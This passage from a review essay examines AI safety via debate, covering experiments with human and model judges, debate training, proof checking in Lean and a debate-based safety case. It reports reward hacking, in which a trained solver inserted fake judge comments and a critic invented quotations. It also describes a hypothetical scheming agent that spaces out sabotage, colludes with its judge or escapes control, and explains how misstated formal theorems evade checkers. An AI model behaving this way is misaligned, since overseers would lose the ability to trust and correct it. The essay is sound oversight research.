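In the same experiments, the number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People also barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was only weakly correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". An honest debater therefore can't rely on the judge to spot a false claim, and has to expose it.

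Limiting the length of arguments might help. The AI systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation, but only about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to the length and speed of human messages. Under these limits, the systems were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them.

Style can still influence human judges when an opponent argues the other side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Rewriting one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or making them longer, moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was accusing the right person. None of the four kinds of rewriting had a significant effect on its own, and the study used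 only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

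## What experiments with limited judges show

People who are swayed by jargon or longer speeches may still judge better with a debate than without one. Researchers have tested this mostly on questions with known answers, using judges with less information or skill than the debaters. In some experiments the judge can't see a text or image that the debaters can. In others the judge sees everything but isn't good enough at mathematics or programming to solve the problem alone.

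### Judges who can't see the evidence

In Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, the classifier lacked information because it saw only six pixels of each image, while the debating programs saw the whole image. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9%.

Later experiments used a story instead of an image. Only the debaters could read the full story and quote from it, and the judge answered multiple-choice questions about it. Trials in 2022 with debates of one or two turns found no benefit. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges who heard skilled human debaters were right more often than judges who heard from a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) found an advantage with language models as debaters, both when the judges were human and when they were weaker models. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained a model by having it debate itself,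 which improved the judge's accuracy.

These results show that debaters can find the passage a judge needs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the story too, so some of that advantage seems to come from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments.

In a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton, weak models judged stronger ones on mathematics, programming and logic problems, with no text hidden from the judges. Debate wasn't consistently more accurate than letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

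### Why the baseline matters

Most of these studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. The experimenters usually assign the answer and make it wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant then scores 50%, and a more persuasive consultant makes the judge less accurate. In open consultancy the consultant picks its own answer, so a judge who always believes it is as accurate as the model.

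*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. In sessions of about 11 minutes, they questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant with an assigned position. The AI systems had source documents to cite. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

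The consultant's average hides a large difference. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right, but in only 37% when it was wrong. If judges reacted in the same way to a consultant that chose its own answers, their accuracy would depend on how often it was right:

| Consultant's answers that are right | Judges' expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 61% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% |

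Debate, at 70.1%, beats the first consultant, ties with the second and loses to the third. Judges who knew that a consultant was usually right would probably trust it even more. This would help them on average but hurt them when the consultant was wrong.

Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy as a baseline, because a model that has to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse is an artificially weak adviser. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether debate improves on how people use AI now. But oversight is mainly for the cases where the AI is wrong, and in the calculation above, a consultant that is right 90% of the time still leads judges to the wrong answer most of the times it is wrong. Assigned consultancy gives cases where the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the total weight.

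Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. In their own experiments, two-sided arguments helped only when the model was wrong. Kenton's 2024 study found a similar pattern with AI judges.

### People judging AI debates

In the COVID-19 trial, debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to be talked out of correct answers. Judges with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges ended up right after 69.0% of debates and 64.3% of consultancies, a difference that was not statistically significant.

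In the human trials reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 507 people judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges had no expertise in the topic, and about half started with a false belief about it. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

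The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ten points below the consultancy group, so part of its gain may be a return towards chance. The percentages imply about 92 judges, and with so few, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. However, people in another condition read debates of the same kind before discussing them with others. Combined, the two groups were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, which is unlikely to result from guessing.

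Judges' confidence was a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of judges. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before they decided did not improve accuracy.

Liu and colleagues' detective trial is less encouraging. The judges knew only what the debaters told them about the story. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time otherwise. Speaking first may not explain the difference, because each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, and the two in which the culprit's accuser went first may have been easier. If each speaking order accounted for about half the judgments, the judges were right only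 about 52% of the time overall.

Liu and colleagues had rewritten one side of most of these debates to exploit a bias, and nobody judged the stories without a debate, so the trial can't show whether debate helped. It does show that people can read six speeches by capable models, all bound to the same evidence, and do little better than chance. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, but better judges may notice it anyway.

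### Judges who can see the whole problem

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judge was a weaker model that saw the full problem and a proposed answer. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract coloured-grid puzzles. A stronger model, the proposer, gave an answer and argued for it. A critic, played by the same model, then argued that the answer was right or wrong, and the judge decided. The baseline was open consultancy, which had a proposer but no critic.

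Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly even if most answers are right. The effect of adding a critic varied by pair:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
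| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that benefited, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, so a critique can help a judge assess an answer that the judge couldn't have produced.

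In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked answers less often when they had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had verified the answer itself 82% of the time without a critic and 31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the two positions instead of working out who was right.

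This helps explain why reasoning gaps give less consistent results than information gaps. A genuine quotation from a hidden story is useful to almost any judge, but an objection to a program is useful only if the critic is right and the judge can tell. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Their critics were also free to agree with the proposer and weren't trained to win, so the experiment provides little evidence about critics who would mislead the judge.

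Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds changed few verdicts. These experiments showed no sign of the power that long debates have in the PSPACE theorem, but the judge could read the whole answer and so had less need for a long debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives evidence that a judge can be too weak to benefit from debate. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% before the debates to 47.5% after them. Larger models started at 85% or more, probably because they had learned the facts in training, so debate had little to add. GPT-5.2 was far more accurate without a debate than people were after one. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than three, as one would expect if copies make the same mistakes.

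### Training the debaters

A model rewarded for winning debates may search harder for the judge's weaknesses than one only prompted to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard mathematics questions, with a frozen, smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw the whole question but could solve only about 67% of such questions itself.

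In the baseline, a model playing Alice wrote a solution and earned a reward when the judge approved it. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution and earned the share of the reward that Alice didn't get. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results, not to train either version.

Without an opponent, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her rewards kept rising while her answers got worse. She added comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did so in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

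With Bob, these tricks didn't become common. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues trained her on the true answers. The two-point gain is small, but her accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because trainers without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop.

But Bob could also fool the judge. In early runs he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited him to 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues also mention a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which training made the solver more accurate but taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

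Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge, even though her replies relied on bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. Unlike in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, an extra round helped here, but only with the weaker judge.

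In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train Bob. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie assumes that the judge will recognise a good refutation. But it was hard to convince this judge with a true critique, and long critiques were persuasive whether or not they were true.

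### One model questioning another

Zhang and colleagues simulated a review with one prover and one verifier, both language models. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and lists claims that support the answer. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part of the argument, and the prover can defend the answer or change it. Zhang and colleagues then compared the answers that the verifier accepted unchanged with all the others. If the questioning works, the answers accepted unchanged should be right more often.

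They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam:

| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Right when accepted unchanged | Right otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 51% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 98% | 63% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 91% |
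| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 22% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 31% |

For two pairs, accepted answers to the science questions were more likely to be right than answers that weren't accepted. For the Gemini pair, acceptance made little difference because Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly always right. On the harder questions, Haiku's acceptance no longer indicated that an answer was right, since it accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may lack the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenge only the ones it partly understands.

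With the same two models, the method therefore looked reliable on GPQA Diamond but unreliable on harder problems. A developer who had tested the pair only on GPQA Diamond would have had good reason to trust Haiku's acceptances, but would have been wrong to trust them on the harder problems.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet the correct answers to the science questions and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, or 9% when Sonnet also knew that its verifier was a smaller model, but the increase was not statistically significant. Haiku had accepted 15% of the wrong answers Sonnet gave when trying to answer correctly. Perhaps Sonnet's own mistakes fell on questions that Haiku also found hard, whereas the instruction made Sonnet lie about easy questions as well. If so, the acceptance rate for planted lies may underestimate how often a verifier accepts real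 errors.

No people took part in these simulations, and the verifier didn't follow the rule for accumulating evidence in Zhang and colleagues' theorems. A person might check different things than Haiku did, and might tire before the end of the review.

### What an answer key supplies

All these comparisons are possible because the experimenters have answer keys. They can assign the correct answer to one side and count how often that side wins. They can also look separately at the sessions in which the consultant was wrong, which were the most informative part of the COVID-19 trial.

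Answer keys can contain errors. Debaters' arguments led Elasky and colleagues to find mismatches between the instructions and the tests in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no topic experts checked them.

Even a perfect key to the final answers doesn't show whether a judge rejected a wrong answer for the right reason. If a judge rejects a flawed proof because the critic sounded confident, the experiment counts this as a success. To test for this, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions in medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Most of the flawed solutions are labelled with the error's location or a description of it. One subset contains arguments that correctly call a program right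 or wrong but misidentify what is wrong with it, so a judge who checks only the verdict would accept them.

Such labels could show whether a drop in accuracy on harder questions comes from judges making more random mistakes or from debaters winning more often with false objections. Producing them takes a lot of expert work, though. Recchia and colleagues used a language model to decide whether a tested model had found the same error as the expert, so this score also depends on an AI judge.

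Without an answer key, researchers can check little more than consistency. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes 60 debates between different models, in which a jury of AI systems picked the winners. The researchers had no way to tell whether the jury's verdicts were correct, so they based their main findings instead on the fact that a model debating a copy of itself should expect to win half the time. If both copies say they have a 70% chance of winning, they are overconfident, but this doesn't show which copy is right about the question.

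Agreement between judges or a judge's growing approval is also weak evidence of correctness without an answer key. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, trainers who lacked the true answers would have seen the judge approve more and more of Alice's solutions.

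## When a safety argument may assume a reliable checker

When an AI proves a new theorem, a computer can check every step of the proof, even though nobody has an answer key. Such a program is close to an ideal verifier, so proof checking is a good case for studying what a safety argument gains from having one.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A mathematician or an AI writes the definitions, the statement and the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof one step at a time. If a proof concludes *B* from "*A* implies *B*" and "*A*", the kernel confirms that both have proofs and that the *A* in one is exactly the *A* in the other. It rejects the proof if the two differ by even a minus sign.

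A correct kernel rejects any proof containing a step that doesn't follow, whether the proof came from a careless person, a faulty search program or a dishonest AI. People therefore have to trust the kernel, but they don't need to trust the proof's author.

A soundness bug is a mistake in the checker that lets it accept a false statement. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, an earlier version, in its entire release history. But in July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had skipped a check on one unusual kind of definition. A separately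 written checker called nanoda also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. The developers had a fix an hour after the bug report.

People disagree about how much a second checker helps. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) mentions no known case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura points out that one false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and that an up-to-date copy of the checker nanoda would have rejected it. They can both be right, because a second checker makes a false proof harder to construct even if nobody has yet seen it stop one.

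Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a proof that one of them, con-leche, is consistent, meaning that it can't accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular. The proof also doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. A translation of con-leche into another programming language, Rust, guards against these, since the two compilers are unlikely to share a bug. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

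Joachim Breitner, the developer of con-leche, attributes the bugs found in 2026 to AI models becoming very good at finding them (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked. Still, the kernel's clean record under human users turned out to be weak evidence of how it would do once strong AI models searched it for bugs. The same is probably true of human judges, whose record so far comes mostly from debaters who weren't trying very hard to find the judges' weaknesses.

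### What a formal proof leaves to people

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that the other two relied on.

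About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three that were withdrawn did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. Lean would have rejected a proof containing the mistaken step. However, the withdrawals are only weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable, because all three resulted from a single mistake. More than half of the papers had no code, so that mistake was more likely than not to fall among them by chance.

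Lean code also doesn't always prove what the paper claims. OpenAI released code for 290 theorems, but for about 38 the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions formalisations of "many of the proofs" and promises more. But someone who saw only that a paper had code, and that the code passed, could easily conclude that Lean had checked the main theorem.

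Even when the code seems to state the main theorem, the statement can be subtly wrong. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In essence, the false version runs as follows:

For every even number *n* ≥ 6, there are primes *p* and *q* such that (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0.

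This statement resembles Goldbach's conjecture but doesn't express it, because Lean's ordinary subtraction on whole numbers never goes below zero. For example, 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for every *n*, which makes the proof trivial. Six kernels accepted the proof, correctly, because the statement is true. When Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, 6.

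Other mistakes are easier to catch. Xena gives a version of Fermat's last theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. This version is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove it, and the failure would alert people to the mistake. A misstatement is most dangerous when it makes the theorem easier to prove, and an AI rewarded for accepted proofs has an incentive to find such misstatements.

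Reading the statement carefully is often enough, but some statements are very long. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines on top of Lean's standard library. The AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through. If one of the groups were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and therefore unprovable. This reasoning works for mistakes like the one about Fermat but not for mistakes like the one about Goldbach.

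Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, also point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The formal proof establishes its own theorem either way, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, and a mathematician can still read most ordinary theorems without trouble, but it suggests that no program will take over this part of the checking completely.

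*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends that someone trustworthy write the theorem statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then runs the untrusted proof in a sandbox and confirms that it proves exactly this statement. The manual treats AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious. It lists human error in the trusted statement among the things that can still go wrong even with comparator.

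### The rules of Go

The game rules used to train AlphaZero are another reliable checker. They have an advantage over Lean because winning at Go just means having the higher score under the rules, so a program that scores the game correctly can't be wrong about who won.

To make this possible, programmers had to change the game slightly. People usually end a game by using their judgement to agree which stones are dead. Programs usually play under rules that count every stone still on the board, so a player who wants a dead stone removed has to capture it. Strong players rarely notice the difference, but it makes the program's goal a formal version of the game people play.

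The score in Go also measures only who won. Someone training a program to play instructive games for beginners could not use it, and would need somebody to judge what beginners learn. Most of the tasks for which researchers propose debate and amplification resemble this one in needing somebody to judge the result.

### Where the debate safety case needs good judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

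1. Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play (an "approximate global equilibrium" of the game).
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. This error rate stays below some limit ε while the agent is in use, because training continues.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids trying certain strong arguments, so that training never rewards them. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting this but no method yet.

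The second claim involves human judges. Since nobody can compare the agent's answers with the truth, the argument relies on an imagined process called *M*, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and presents every path to a simulated human judge. The online version from UK AISI, the researchers' institute, compares a single debate to a single game of Go, which gives some evidence about which player is better.

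*M* is an idealised verifier with practically unlimited computation. The developer has to argue that its answers are mostly true, because *M*, unlike HCH, isn't correct by definition. This argument requires that the judges in *M* are good enough. Buhl and colleagues list "good human input" among their key assumptions, meaning both that people's judgements have limited systematic error and that the AI model simulating these people adds only limited systematic error.

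Trial debates could provide evidence about people's own errors. In mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers, although judges who do well there may do worse elsewhere. On other questions, researchers can check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether the judges fall for known biases, but this misses unknown biases. UK AISI also concedes that it is hard to say how low systematic error must be, and expects good human input to be one of the most difficult parts of the case.

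The simulated judge could also collude with the agent. UK AISI suggests showing that the judge isn't capable of this kind of deception. A judge doesn't need to be superhuman, and a fairly weak model plausibly lacks this capability, but a model capable enough to do the job may have it.

Good judges wouldn't be enough either. If a dishonest debater shifts the meaning of a word between subclaims, as in the iceberg debate, each verdict can be right while *M*'s answer is wrong. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the sketch, has no cross-examination to prevent this.

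*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. In industries where failures kill people, engineers use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly used one to justify a system they have already built. Buhl and colleagues do plan for training to continue during use, but this would change the debaters, so trial debates held before launch would gradually become outdated as evidence about the judges.

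### Why the sketch covers only low-stakes settings

Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. If one bad decision can do at most ρ damage and the agent makes *k* decisions before its next round of training, it can do at most ρ × *k* damage in that time. For example, if its worst decision wastes a day of computing time and it is retrained after every 100 decisions, it can waste at most 100 days of computing time before retraining. But if a single decision could let the agent escape from the datacentre, ρ is enormous, and retraining more often hardly helps.

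Over *T* decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows only in proportion to

ρ × *k* × √*T*,

so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. This result assumes a perfect training objective, however, and the objective depends on the judges.

The imagined agent therefore works under tight restrictions. It runs for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and does one or two weeks' worth of human work. It then sends out a research paper, and the developers reset everything. They use the paper only if it survives several separate debates. Questions about values are excluded, partly because people are more likely to be biased about them.

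The fourth claim also depends on how many bad decisions sabotage would take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent makes 10,000 decisions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, an average of 10 bad decisions per run, and that sabotage takes 30 in one run. If bad decisions occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about one in four million. But an agent trying to sabotage the research could behave perfectly in two runs out of three and make 30 bad decisions in the third. The average would still be 10, and a third of the runs would produce sabotaged papers. To keep that share below 1% without assuming independence, the error rate would have to be about 0.003%.

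UK AISI assumes the worst about each error, because the errors that remain are ones the judges miss, and a scheming agent would choose them carefully. In this example, the judges' systematic errors would therefore have to allow the agent fewer than one bad decision in 30,000. Nobody has shown that human judges are close to this accurate on open research questions, and Buhl and colleagues say that a strong argument of this kind isn't possible yet.

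In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim is false by definition. The third is also doubtful, because an agent that had only pretended to share its developers' goals during training could cause a catastrophe at its first opportunity, and retraining it afterwards would be too late.

### Leaving something out and assuming something false

Onora O'Neill, writing about ethics in the 1980s, distinguished abstraction, which leaves out a feature without denying it, from idealisation, which assumes a feature that the real thing doesn't have. An argument about "a judge who checks one step" is abstract because it doesn't mention whether the judge is tired, while an argument about "a judge who never makes a mistake" is idealised.

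The difference affects which judges a conclusion applies to. An argument that doesn't depend on whether the judge is tired also holds for tired judges, but an argument that assumes the judge never makes mistakes doesn't establish anything about judges who do. O'Neill worried that idealised theories are mistaken for merely abstract ones, and so seem to apply to far more people than they do.

By this standard, the soundness theorem of Zhang and colleagues is fairly abstract. It applies to any reviewer who does each check correctly with at least a certain probability, regardless of what makes the reviewer that reliable. The PSPACE theorem is idealised, because its proof needs a judge who makes no mistakes.

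Idealised theories can still be useful. In 2007 the philosopher of science Michael Weisberg described Galilean idealisation, in which scientists assume something false to make a problem manageable and intend to remove the assumption later. A physicist might first work out how a ball rolls down a slope without friction and then add friction. The intention to add friction later justifies the simpler model only if someone can eventually do it.

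Research on debate partly fits this description. Doubly-efficient debate removed the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computation, and Irving's ε-fraction model allows for some wrong human answers. But each result kept other idealisations, and nobody has removed them all at once.

### Three tests for an assumed checker

Neither O'Neill nor Weisberg wrote about AI oversight. But their distinctions suggest three questions to ask about any checker that a safety argument assumes:

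- **Can anyone build it?** If so, the assumption is simply true, or close to it, and there is little idealisation left to justify.
- **Does the guarantee weaken gradually as the checker gets worse?** If so, people can replace the ideal checker with a real one and still know something.
- **Is the assumed property independent of what is in dispute?** If not, the argument assumes what it was supposed to show.

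An argument doesn't need a "yes" to all three. A guarantee that fails abruptly is tolerable if the checker almost never errs, and a checker that nobody can build is tolerable if the guarantee survives the errors of one that people can build. Independence is harder to do without. The following verdicts are an application of these questions, and the works discussed don't make them:

| Assumed checker | Can anyone build it? | Gradual? | Independent? |
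|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the PSPACE theorem | For steps a program can check | No | Depends on the question |
| HCH | No | Unknown | Only for what the person would conclude |
| A proof assistant | Yes | No | Yes, for whether the proof is valid |
| The judges in the safety case | Unknown | Partly | Partly |

The PSPACE theorem's guarantee does not weaken gradually as the judge gets worse, because a single error can break it. In the debate about the number of primes among 1.1 trillion integers, suppose the judge's only error is believing that 91 (7 × 13) is prime. Alice can overstate the count by one and put the extra prime at 91. Everything else she says is true, so Bob gains nothing by disputing it, and he loses if he disputes 91. The ε-fraction model lets Bob correct the judge about 91, but it would also let him overwrite the answer for a real prime. An honest Alice would then lose,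 because one wrong answer makes the exact count wrong.

Assuming a reliable checker hardly matters when debaters are counting primes, since a computer can test whether 91 is prime, and the answer doesn't depend on the total they claim. The assumption matters more for a question such as whether an AI is scheming. No program can judge the final steps of that debate, and assuming that people judge them correctly comes close to assuming that people can already recognise scheming.

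HCH can define what Hugh would conclude with enormous help, but it doesn't guarantee that he would be right. An argument about training must also establish how much worse the answers get if the model only approximates HCH. Small errors could be harmless or could grow at every level of the tree, and no general result rules out such growth.

A single bug can void a proof assistant's guarantee entirely, because a bug that allows a proof of one contradiction allows a proof of anything. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) confirms that the July bug could defeat even comparator. A safety argument may still rely on Lean because its kernel is small, several independent versions exist, and people can repair a bug and run every old proof again. De Moura reports that con-leche can recheck Lean's entire standard mathematical library in about 100 seconds. Human judges lack this last safeguard,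 because nobody can repair their biases in an hour and then have them judge a year of debates again in two minutes.

The kernel's reliability also does not depend on the theorem in dispute, since the same program would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. However, the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. A safety argument would have to establish in some other way that the statement means what people intended. For example, a formal proof that a program never sends data to an outside address would be valuable, but somebody would have to decide that this is what "safe" should mean for that program.

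The safety case is the only one of the four that makes good human judgement an explicit claim with supporting evidence. Its guarantee weakens gradually as the error rate rises, because more bad decisions are expected, but safety is lost once there are enough of them for sabotage. The claim can also be only partly tested without assuming that an AI is honest. Researchers can measure how well people judge mathematical debates without knowing whether the agent is honest. But assuming that the simulated judge is honest would be circular, as with other AI judges. Evidence that the judge is too weak to deceive anyone would avoid this, as long as the tests of its abilities don't rely on its cooperation.
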